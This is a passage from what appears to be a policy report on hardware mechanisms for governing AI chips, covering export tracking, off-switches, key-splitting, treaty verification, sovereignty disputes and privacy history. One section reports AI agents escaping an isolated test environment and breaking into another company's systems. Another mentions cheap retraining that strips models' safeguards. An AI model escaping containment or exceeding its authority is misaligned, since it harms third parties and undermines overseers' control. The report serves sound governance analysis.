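| Correcting a faulty robot fleet | Identify, update and safely stop each robot | The manufacturer, if the robots are online | Proof of which robot runs which software |
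| Stopping agents on their developer's servers | Notice the problem and stop the agents within minutes | The developer or its cloud company | A brake that software cannot disable |

### Finding diverted chips

Hardware would help most with tracking chips after export. An exporter knows who first buys its chips but soon loses track of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a handful of large distributors that supply a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The Commerce Department's export records show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it still has.

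A signed reply from the chip fills this gap because a replica server with a copied serial number could not produce one. The regulator does not need the power to switch anything off, and the checks can be useful even if they miss many chips. If a smuggler diverts 1,000 chips and only 100 of them fail a check, investigators still know which buyer to visit. Recovering the chips then requires help from local police and courts.

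### Withdrawing an openly published model

Suppose researchers discover that a model anyone can download gives reliable help with making a biological weapon. The developer and hosting platforms can take down the file, and cloud companies can forbid customers to run it. These steps would shut down large public services and discourage casual users, but they would not affect people who already have the file. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

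Even users who installed a safer version could undo the correction. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers compromised models' safeguards by retraining the models on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Gomes wants hardware to tie the most capable models to registered, attested copies, so that nobody could secretly duplicate them. That could work for a model whose developer has always kept the parameters encrypted, but not for one that is already on people's computers. Hardware therefore offers no realistic way to recall a model once its developer has published it.

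### Correcting a faulty robot fleet

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 delivery robots and learns that the latest version of their AI model sometimes fails to notice kerbs. It has to find the robots running that version, stop them somewhere safe and send a correction. Ordinary serial numbers, sales records and an update service are enough for most of this. Waymo, for example, updated thousands of cars in 13 days without chip licensing.

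A secure chip can prove which robot is reporting and which software it has loaded, so an owner could not pretend to have installed a corrective update. A regulator could also count the corrected robots itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's figures. Robots that are offline, or whose second owners never registered them, are harder to reach, and the chip cannot help the manufacturer find one that is offline.

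An expiring licence would eventually stop the robots that missed the update, but it would also stop healthy robots that had been out of contact for too long. Designers would have to ensure that a robot whose licence expires mid-journey finishes that journey but doesn't start another.

### Stopping agents on their developer's own servers

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, so a faster off-switch would not have helped.

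A developer in this position already has the logs, the accounts and the power switch. It mainly needs monitoring that detects when an agent has exceeded its authority, and chip-level signals are poor evidence of this. An operating licence would not help either, because the developer's chips would have a valid one.

Hardware could provide a way to stop agents in the rare case that they have taken over the software meant to stop them. Signed logs could also let an outsider check the developer's account of an incident. Neither mechanism replaces monitoring what the agents do.

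### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms include inspections and export controls as well as functions inside chips. Some appear twice because a simple version is closer to deployment than a secure one.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Cutting off cloud customers, export controls, licensing through reports |
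| Near-term | Customer identity checks, location tracking, chip registers, workload classification that resists evasion | Attestation with commercial chips | External limits on cluster size, controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Private checks of workloads, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG, attestation that resists states | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences that the chip enforces |
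| Speculative | None | Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Networking limits built into chips, political acceptance of remote disabling |

The mechanisms that are ready to use mostly provide monitoring or rely on a company's cooperation. They suit a government regulating firms on its own territory. An agreement between rivals would need stronger tools, such as secure counters and off-switches, which Ansari finds are the least mature.

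The ratings are one author's judgement from published literature, and a few already look too cautious. Ansari rates location tracking one step below the top, even though the top rating requires only a functional prototype and researchers have demonstrated location tracking on an H100. Ansari also writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work across several chips, but Nvidia's Hopper generation already has an eight-GPU mode.

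Even so, the timetable is tight. By CNAS's estimates, which Ansari uses, a programme that began in late 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Hardware rules depend on the leverage that comes from a few firms making nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one.

### Which opponents they could withstand

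Ansari does not score every mechanism against every opponent, but distinguishes three levels of threat.

Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly attack software. They might alter poorly protected firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit a flaw in how a chip checks its licence. Signed firmware, secure boot and a hardware root of trust can address these attacks in principle, and high-end chips already have versions of all three.

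Well-funded criminals and other non-state groups could also attack a chip physically. With equipment on sale today, they could infer a secret from the chip's power use or disturb its voltage so that it skips a licence check. Ansari doubts that the small security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design have room for good defences against these attacks. The transistor limit per block looks tight once engineers add circuits to detect glitches and mask power use.

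States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. Ansari thinks no design will reliably prevent this, but that states could not afford to do it to thousands of chips one at a time. A back door that an agent inserted at the design firm or factory would be more serious, because it would affect an entire production run.

Ansari recommends making evasion more expensive than compliance for firms and criminals, and ensuring that tampering by a state leaves evidence for inspectors. This is a sensible standard for rules about large clusters, but it offers less protection against a single copy of a stolen model, which needs only a few dozen chips to run.

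### Verifying an international agreement

If governments agree to limit dangerous AI work, they may want to check one another's compliance. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this task into three problems: keeping monitored sites within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. They compare eight proposals and find that most attention has gone to the monitored sites.

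They consider the first two problems solvable with sufficiently intrusive measures. Inspectors could work inside every declared site and, if all else failed, cut its power. Governments could track new chips from the factory because production depends on few companies. TSMC dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

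Finding hidden sites is much harder, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller. The first three columns below summarise Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The last is a simple calculation of how soon a site could reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
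|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 116 days |

The evidence for the 10 MW line comes from one project, which trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is limited and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, an owner trying to hide a data centre could generate electricity on site and disguise the cooling. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

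Sales records narrow the search for hidden AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

The importance of detecting small clusters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Two of the eight proposals ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take even 10,000 H100s more than three years. MIRI's treaty would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and clusters near that size are far too small for a satellite to find. An agreement about running dangerous models would face the same difficulty, because a single container could hold enough chips to run a copy.

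Ansari thinks the main obstacle to a treaty is that secure counters, proofs of training and off-switches do not exist yet. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors with access to the power supply could manage without them, and worry more about sites that inspectors never learn of. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection but does not say how small a site it could find. Ansari also expects control over chip production to weaken within about a decade, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten consider this unlikely in the coming years.

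Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with Ansari partly because they make different assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten leave politics and cost aside and assume that states have admitted the inspectors, while Ansari asks which mechanisms states might accept. Hardware would matter more for systems in everyday use than Koopmanschap and Barten's worst case suggests, because cutting the power to a data centre also stops the work it does for hospitals and banks. A chip that could prove it was doing only permitted work would let that work continue.

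Better checks on declared chips cannot make up for failing to find undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on every prompt, reply and tool call to detect prohibited research. It assumes that inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips, and acknowledges that the method's effectiveness depends on this. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. They suggest using export controls to test verification methods before a wider AI agreement depends on them.

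### Limits on coverage

**Chips already sold.** Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers very roughly half a per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's total. Gomes argues that new rules can start with new chips, as governments did when they phased out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because one old cluster may be enough to run a dangerous model, whereas pollution from old cars fell as people replaced them.

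**Chips from other makers.** An American requirement would not bind Huawei. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of China's chip industry. One describes it as generations behind in key areas, while another finds that some Chinese chips approach recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theory study in which overly strict export controls encouraged a rival to develop its own technology faster. Compulsory off-switches might similarly encourage customers who can buy elsewhere to do so.

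**Consumer devices.** Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis, so even a treaty that met all their conditions would not cover a compressed model running on a home computer. Regulators could lower the threshold to include such machines, but according to research Ansari cites, this would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would only have halved the price, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, presumably from smaller models and better software. A computing limit that covers a dangerous ability today may no longer cover it in two years. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one,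 or improve an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the computing that its original training required.

Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which would make the traffic hard to recognise. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest models. Running a trained model across many sites is much easier, because copies that answer separate requests do not need to communicate. An operator could run hundreds of agents from small sites in a dozen countries, and no single site would use enough power or chips to attract attention.

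## Security and sovereignty objections to central control

A regulator that could switch off a million AI chips would have to keep anyone else from gaining that power. A chip accepts a command, licence or update if it has a valid signature, whether the person using the signing key is the regulator, a thief or a foreign spy. An attacker normally has to break into companies one at a time, but a single signing key could work against every chip that accepts it. CrowdStrike's faulty file accidentally crashed about 8.5 million computers, which gives some idea of what a deliberate attack through a similar channel could do.

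### What a signing key is worth to an attacker

The danger depends on what the key signs and whether the attacker wants to use the key or stop its owner from using it.

| Key | If an attacker can use it | If nobody can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Malicious firmware passes the checks on every chip | Chips get no more security repairs |
| Operating licences | Banned chips can keep running | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |
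| Stop commands | Every connected chip stops | The regulator has to wait for licences to expire |

An attacker could therefore do more harm by destroying the licence key than by stealing it.

An organisation can make theft difficult by storing the signing key in hardware that never releases it, but this does not protect against insiders or government orders. An engineer can hide a flaw in a genuine update, which colleagues will then sign in the normal way. A government with jurisdiction over the key holder can order it to sign, and perhaps forbid it to tell anyone.

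### Makers already hold signing keys

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that the world has lived with this danger for years. Nvidia, Intel and AMD sign the firmware for their own chips. Someone who stole Nvidia's key could sign firmware that stops a GPU from working, and the US government could try to force Nvidia to do the same.

The reply is correct that chip owners already face some risk, but a governance power would add to it in several ways. The owner of an ordinary GPU can usually decline a firmware update, or wait a few months to see whether it causes problems for others. Forced updates would remove that choice, so an owner who suspected that an update was malicious would have to install it or lose the use of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of an update every three months, and the authority could shorten that interval.

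Licensing keys would also be used more often than firmware-signing keys. A maker might sign new firmware a few times a year and keep its key disconnected the rest of the time, whereas a licensing authority would sign every day, perhaps billions of times. Its signing machines would have to accept a steady flow of outside requests, and each request would be a chance to attack them.

The largest difference between a built-in off-switch and Nvidia's existing firmware is probably political. To sabotage a foreign customer through the firmware today, a government would need engineers to write a hidden function, test it and keep it secret, and Nvidia would have strong reasons to resist. If the chips came with an off-switch, engineers would already have written and tested the function, and a minister would only have to decide to use it in a trade dispute.

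Designers can keep the most destructive functions off the network. In the FlexHEG design, a chip that detects tampering could destroy itself by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and his co-authors would keep that circuit separate from the processor that accepts updates, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An off-switch cannot have the same protection, because it has to work remotely.

### China's questions to Nvidia

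On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's statement, given in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited serious security issues in Nvidia's chips and American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

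None of this shows that the H20 had a back door. The lawmakers were asking for functions they believed the chips lacked, and even a mature technology may be absent from a particular product. But members of Congress and think tanks had publicly proposed versions of American control over Chinese computers, so the regulator did not have to invent the idea.

Nvidia replied the next day that its products have no back doors allowing remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). Within a week, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, had published a longer answer, which MLex covered on 6 August (*Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that such functions exist and argues that they never should, which put the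 company at odds with some policymakers in Washington as well as with Beijing.

Reber mainly argues that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency with a "key escrow" system that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found exploitable flaws in it, and the government's access damaged users' confidence. Reber also rejects the comparison with phones that can be wiped remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature. He likens a hardware off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

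The post is persuasive about concentrated power but less so about secrecy. Much of it argues against hidden back doors, which hardly anyone defends, while most policy proposals describe functions that would be set out in law and known to buyers. Nvidia is itself a single point of failure, since it controls its chips' firmware and the certificates used for their attestation. It also has a commercial reason to oppose a feature that might drive customers away.

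On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work. This complicated Nvidia's return to a market that the Trump administration had just reopened. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, but TRT World reported that analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy it.

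It is hard to say how much business Nvidia lost because of the back-door suspicions, since China also has its own chip makers to promote and American export rules have cut off sales at other times. Still, the timing suggests that the suspicions gave Beijing a reason, or at least a respectable excuse, to steer buyers elsewhere.

### Reporting a location and switching off a chip

Nvidia has since required some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, accepting the less drastic half of what American lawmakers wanted. According to Global Times (2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

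This is mostly consistent with Reber's post, which approved of monitoring software that customers know about and agree to. Customers' agreement now means less, because a cloud company that dislikes the software may have no other comparable supplier. But the software can only read data from the GPU, so Nvidia can require it and still oppose off-switches.

Mistakes and break-ins do less harm at a service that only reports where chips are than at one that can disable them. If a location service wrongly places a chip in China, an investigator calls the owner while the chip keeps working. If hackers break into the service, they get a rough map of the world's AI chips, which would interest spies but would not stop any computation. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* puts the accuracy of the H100 demonstration at about 500 km, which is not close enough to find a building. A mistake or break-in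 at a service that can disable chips could halt every customer's work before anyone had investigated.

The distinction between checking a chip's location and disabling it disappears if the check can trigger a shutdown. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a chip that moves to an unauthorised area would automatically shut down or limit itself. Under that rule, an attacker who could falsify the location check could also switch off the chip. Beijing can therefore reasonably ask what a later update could add, even to software that only reads data. A company's assurance about future updates is weak evidence, since its government might overrule it.

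### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department made a similar accusation against an American supplier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a contract that barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

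The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. In a court filing, the department said that Anthropic might disable or alter the model if the company felt its "red lines" were being crossed, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

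Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" for a model the Pentagon had deployed, no technical ability to control it and no way to see how it was used. In more detailed evidence to the California court, Anthropic said that after handing the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the parameters or shut the model down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The Pentagon's version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything.

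The government did not rebut this. At a March hearing it conceded having no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly" lacked back-door access. The court set aside the designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

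Hegseth had also used a second law, and Anthropic had challenged that decision in the appeals court in Washington, DC, which ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. The first law covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that the second law requires no bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might do so again in ways that blocked national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

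A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one government agency. The California court did not find a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sinister, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second law required malicious intent too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

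The two rulings do not conflict over remote access, because neither rests on a finding that Anthropic could remotely switch off Claude in a military system. The Washington ruling concerns the influence a supplier has even without an off-switch. The supplier decides before delivery what the model will refuse to do, and it can decline to supply the next version. Attestation would reveal neither, because a model that its developer trained to refuse a task still has a valid hash. A buyer can only test each version thoroughly and keep a second supplier available.

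The case also shows how a government reacts when it thinks someone else might control its equipment. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. A foreign defence ministry could make the same argument against American chips with an off-switch, and its argument would be stronger than the Pentagon's because the means of control would actually exist.

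### Countries that buy the chips but do not set the rules

Kellerman calls tracking combined with remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". Most countries neither design advanced AI chips nor have a say in American export law. Their hospitals, banks and ministries would depend on permission from a government that their citizens cannot vote out.

Buyers can depend on a supplier even without an off-switch. Kellerman discusses the rumour that the United States can remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it sells to its allies. No such switch exists, but the jets need American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, all of which the US government could withhold. Buyers of AI chips already depend on the United States in a similar but milder way, since they need new chips and firmware repairs. Someone could therefore argue that an off-switch only formalises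 a power the United States already has.

Short-term chip licences would let the United States put pressure on other countries much faster than it can by stopping sales. A country that can no longer buy American chips keeps the ones it has, probably for years, and can use the time to negotiate or find another supplier. If those chips needed a new licence every 30 days, the country would have a month at most. The United States would also be more tempted to make a threat that takes effect so quickly.

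Buying elsewhere is difficult even for rich countries. The European Union has ASML, and its Chips Act commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip production from 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030. Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach only 11.7 per cent. A smaller country without a company like ASML lacks that bargaining power.

Hardware could in principle protect these countries too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a leading AI developer could place its model on chips held by another state, giving that state private access that the developer could not revoke. The developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. For a country worried about being cut off, this is much better than a lease. The exporting government, however, would have to choose between allowing this arrangement and keeping the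 ability to switch off those chips.

### Publishing the design and inspecting the chips

If FlexHEG were open source, as its designers recommend, every government could check it for back doors. Ansari notes that the designers would build the guarantee processor around an existing open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. A government could also check an update by compiling the published code itself and comparing its hash with that of the signed update. A mismatch would expose changes an insider had made after the review.

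Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to pick finished chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published plans. If every chip had the same back door, inspectors could find it by examining one chip, provided they could recognise it. If an intelligence agency had altered only the 50 chips going to one embassy, a random sample of the year's production would almost certainly miss them. The buyer would need to choose samples from its own deliveries and have access to a laboratory that could examine them.

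The GPU is a bigger gap because Nvidia is unlikely to publish the full design of its most valuable product. A hidden circuit in the GPU could stop the chip when a certain pattern of data arrived, and even an open security processor would detect only ordinary data. Open designs can therefore ease fears about the new control mechanism but do little about China's broader suspicion of American chips.

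### Splitting the keys

FlexHEG would require several signatures for each update, which also reduces the danger of a single stolen key. In a 5-of-7 scheme, five of the seven key holders have to sign, so a thief who stole four keys could not authorize an update.

Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by theft, bribery or a government order. With a single holder, an attacker could forge an update with a probability of 1 in 20. With seven independent holders, the attacker needs at least five of them:

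21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

The probability of compromise is about 6 in a million, more than 8,000 times lower than with a single holder. The 21 is the number of ways to choose five holders out of seven, and the other two terms cover the cases where six or all seven are compromised.

The calculation assumes that the risks to each holder are independent, which is unlikely in practice. Five holders might be in countries that depend on the same ally for their defence. All seven might store their keys in the same model of security device, with the same undiscovered flaw. They might also rely on the same technical report about what an update does, so an attacker could deceive them all with a forged report, without stealing any keys.

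Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared event that compromises every holder it reaches. The table shows how this changes the risk that at least three holders are compromised, and the risk that at least five are, which is enough to forge an update.

| Holders the shared event reaches | At least five compromised | At least three compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 270 |
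| Two | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Three | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 73 |
| Four | 1 in 700 | 1 in 73 |
| Five or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 73 |

If the shared event reaches five holders, it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Adding more holders from the same alliance would then reduce the risk very little, while replacing one of the five with a holder outside the alliance would cut it by a factor of seven. The best group would include rivals who would never give in to the same pressure.

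Rivals are also more likely to refuse to sign, so the last column matters. When a decision needs five of seven signatures, any three holders can block it. If they block a new rule, the old rule stays in force and little harm is done. But if the chips need a fresh licence every month, three holders can shut down every chip in the world by not signing. Even without any shared pressure on the holders, such a shutdown is about 600 times more likely than a forged update.

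The holders could instead let any two of them renew a licence. The chips would then stop only if six holders refused, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10 million if they are independent. But two compromised holders could keep banned chips running, and the chance of that is about 1 in 23, hardly better than with a single holder. Raising the threshold makes a stolen licence less likely but a withheld one more likely, so the designers have to decide which they fear more. For chips in hospitals, they should probably be more worried about a withheld licence.

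Splitting the key also requires deciding who holds a share, and seven holders would leave out nearly every country that depends on foreign chips. Petrie and his co-authors propose technical guarantees partly because it is hard to find an institution that all the major powers trust, but a group of states that controls the updates would need that same trust. Each country could instead license the chips on its own territory. This would settle the sovereignty objection but remove the outside control that made licensing attractive to exporters.

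Requiring five of seven governments to sign each licence would not secure the chips if Nvidia alone could sign firmware that bypassed the licences or disabled the chips, because an attacker would target Nvidia instead. Nvidia's firmware key would have to come under the same rule, so the company would need five outside signatures to repair a flaw in its own product.

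## Privacy and civil liberties

Splitting the signing keys protects chip owners from forged commands, but not from the records that authorised checks create. A regulator, manufacturer or cloud company that collects reports from devices can learn a lot about people and organisations, even if it never disables a chip. How much it learns depends largely on whether each report includes a permanent device identifier.

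### How one number joins separate records

Suppose a household robot gives the same number, 7731, to every system it deals with. Four businesses each keep an ordinary record.

| Record holder | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Robot 7731 downloads its updates from the same home connection every night |
| Repair shop | J. Marsh paid for a new gripper for robot 7731 |
| Pharmacy | Robot 7731 has collected a prescription on each of the last six Mondays |
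| Block of flats across town | Robot 7731 arrives on Friday evenings and leaves on Saturday mornings |

Only the repair shop's record includes a name, but anyone who obtains all four records can match the robot's number in a spreadsheet and learn where J. Marsh lives, that someone in the household may be ill, and where the robot (and perhaps its owner) spends Friday nights. If the robot had given each business a different number, an investigator would have to guess which records belong together from times and places, which is slower and less reliable.

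Records about hardware can also reveal what an organisation is doing. A sales register might show that a laboratory bought 64 chips, a location service that it moved them to a new building, and power readings that they have run day and night since March. A rival could infer from this that the laboratory has started a large project. O'Gara and colleagues say that such leaks could make AI developers race harder, because they would learn of competitors' breakthroughs or fear losing their own.

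A chip keeps its key until somebody replaces the chip, whereas people can delete a browser cookie or open a new account. A second-hand buyer may inherit the previous owner's history.

### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would contain a unique serial number. Langa, a columnist for InformationWeek, explained that any program written to request the 96-bit number could read it. Intel wanted to help companies track their computers and to make online shopping more secure.

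Privacy groups called for a boycott of Intel under the slogan "Big Brother Inside" over its processor serial number. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the number to a Social Security number. Websites already tracked visitors with cookies, but one site's cookie could not identify a visitor to another site. A single number for the whole computer would let sites combine their records about its user. The Center for Democracy and Technology complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, according to the Dutch magazine Computable.

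Intel offered a program that let owners turn off the Pentium III's serial number. In Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK)'s *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, Brian Gladman explained why this might not work. Under Intel's recommended settings, the number was readable when the computer started, and the program hid it only later, while Windows was loading. Any other software on the computer could be set to run in between and read the number. Gladman thought British law would almost certainly forbid this, but noted that the law often exempts police and intelligence agencies. His main complaint was that Intel had weighed the benefits against the risks for owners, who should have decided for themselves.

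Schneier (1999) argued in *Intel's Processor ID* that the processor's ID number would not prevent fraud, because a website could not tell whether the software on a visitor's computer had reported the real number or made one up. Criminals would forge the number, and ordinary users would lose their privacy. The secret key in a modern AI chip prevents this forgery, but it also stops honest owners from making up a number to protect their privacy.

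Schneier saw only one good use for Intel's processor serial number, tracking stolen processors, and Intel had said it would not do that. He doubted that computers were dangerous enough to track individually, as handguns and cars are. Supporters of chip tracking now argue that a small class of computers is dangerous enough.

Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported that Intel eventually agreed to work with computer makers to turn the feature off at the factory. Intel also left it out of its next processor. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, wrote that the company hoped to avoid another privacy campaign. Intel denied this in The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity" around the number. Microsoft told the same outlet that it knew of no software company that had used the feature.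 The protest probably mattered, but Intel was also giving up a feature with few users. Intel said newer technologies, such as those from the trusted-computing alliance, would do the job better.

### Securing a computer against its owner

Those technologies caused a longer dispute. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that they would transfer control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote its software. For example, he said, a film company could refuse to send a film to any player that allowed copying, and a court could order a software company to delete a document from its author's computer.

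Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accepted in *Trusted Computing* (2003) that remote attestation could reveal a virus. But he objected that it works the same way whether a virus or the owner has changed the software, which makes the owner "just another attacker". At the time, some banks required customers to use Microsoft's web browser, and customers got round this by making other browsers look like it. With attestation, a bank could detect the disguised browser and refuse the customer access.

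David Safford, an IBM researcher giving his own views, thought the critics were presenting speculation as fact. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), he pointed out that the security chip stored keys and hashes but could not decide which programs ran. The owner could turn off the whole chip or just the key that identified it. The designers had not tried to protect the chip from physical attacks by its owner, which suggests they did not want to restrain owners.

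Safford was right about the chip IBM was selling, but Schoen was worried about what other companies would demand once such chips were common. Developers replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen answered that people would have little choice if their bank or employer refused to deal with them without it. An overseas cloud company that has to install Nvidia's monitoring software or find another supplier is in a similar position.

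Schoen proposed a compromise called "Owner Override", which would let a person physically at the computer, but not a virus, make it send a false report. A bank would still learn of changes that the owner did not know about, but the owner could conceal deliberate ones. Schoen admitted that this would rule out some uses, such as preventing cheating in online games. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he wrote that the companies resisted the idea. A discussion published by Stanford CIS (2003) considered a legal ban on misusing attestation reports instead, and suggested that lawyers might prefer the ban and technologists the override. The free-software movement rejects both compromises. The GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* holds that a loyal computer must refuse remote attestation altogether.

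Owner Override would make most AI oversight useless, because a smuggler who owns a chip would override its location report. Proposals for AI chips therefore deliberately adopt the approach that Schoen objected to. Their supporters have to argue that a company with 10,000 data-centre chips has a weaker claim to secrecy than a person with a home computer. That argument is reasonable for large companies, but it doesn't justify putting the same controls in a household robot.

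The critics' fears have only partly come true. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) cites researchers' estimate that more than 500 million computers had a version of the security chip, but that owners had turned on only about 5 per cent of the chips. On phones, however, many banking apps now will not run if the owner has modified the operating system. In 2023 Google proposed similar checks for web browsers, then abandoned the plan after protests.

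Civil-liberties groups appear to have published little specifically about AI chips or identities for AI agents, so the arguments about personal computers are the best guide to what they might say.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

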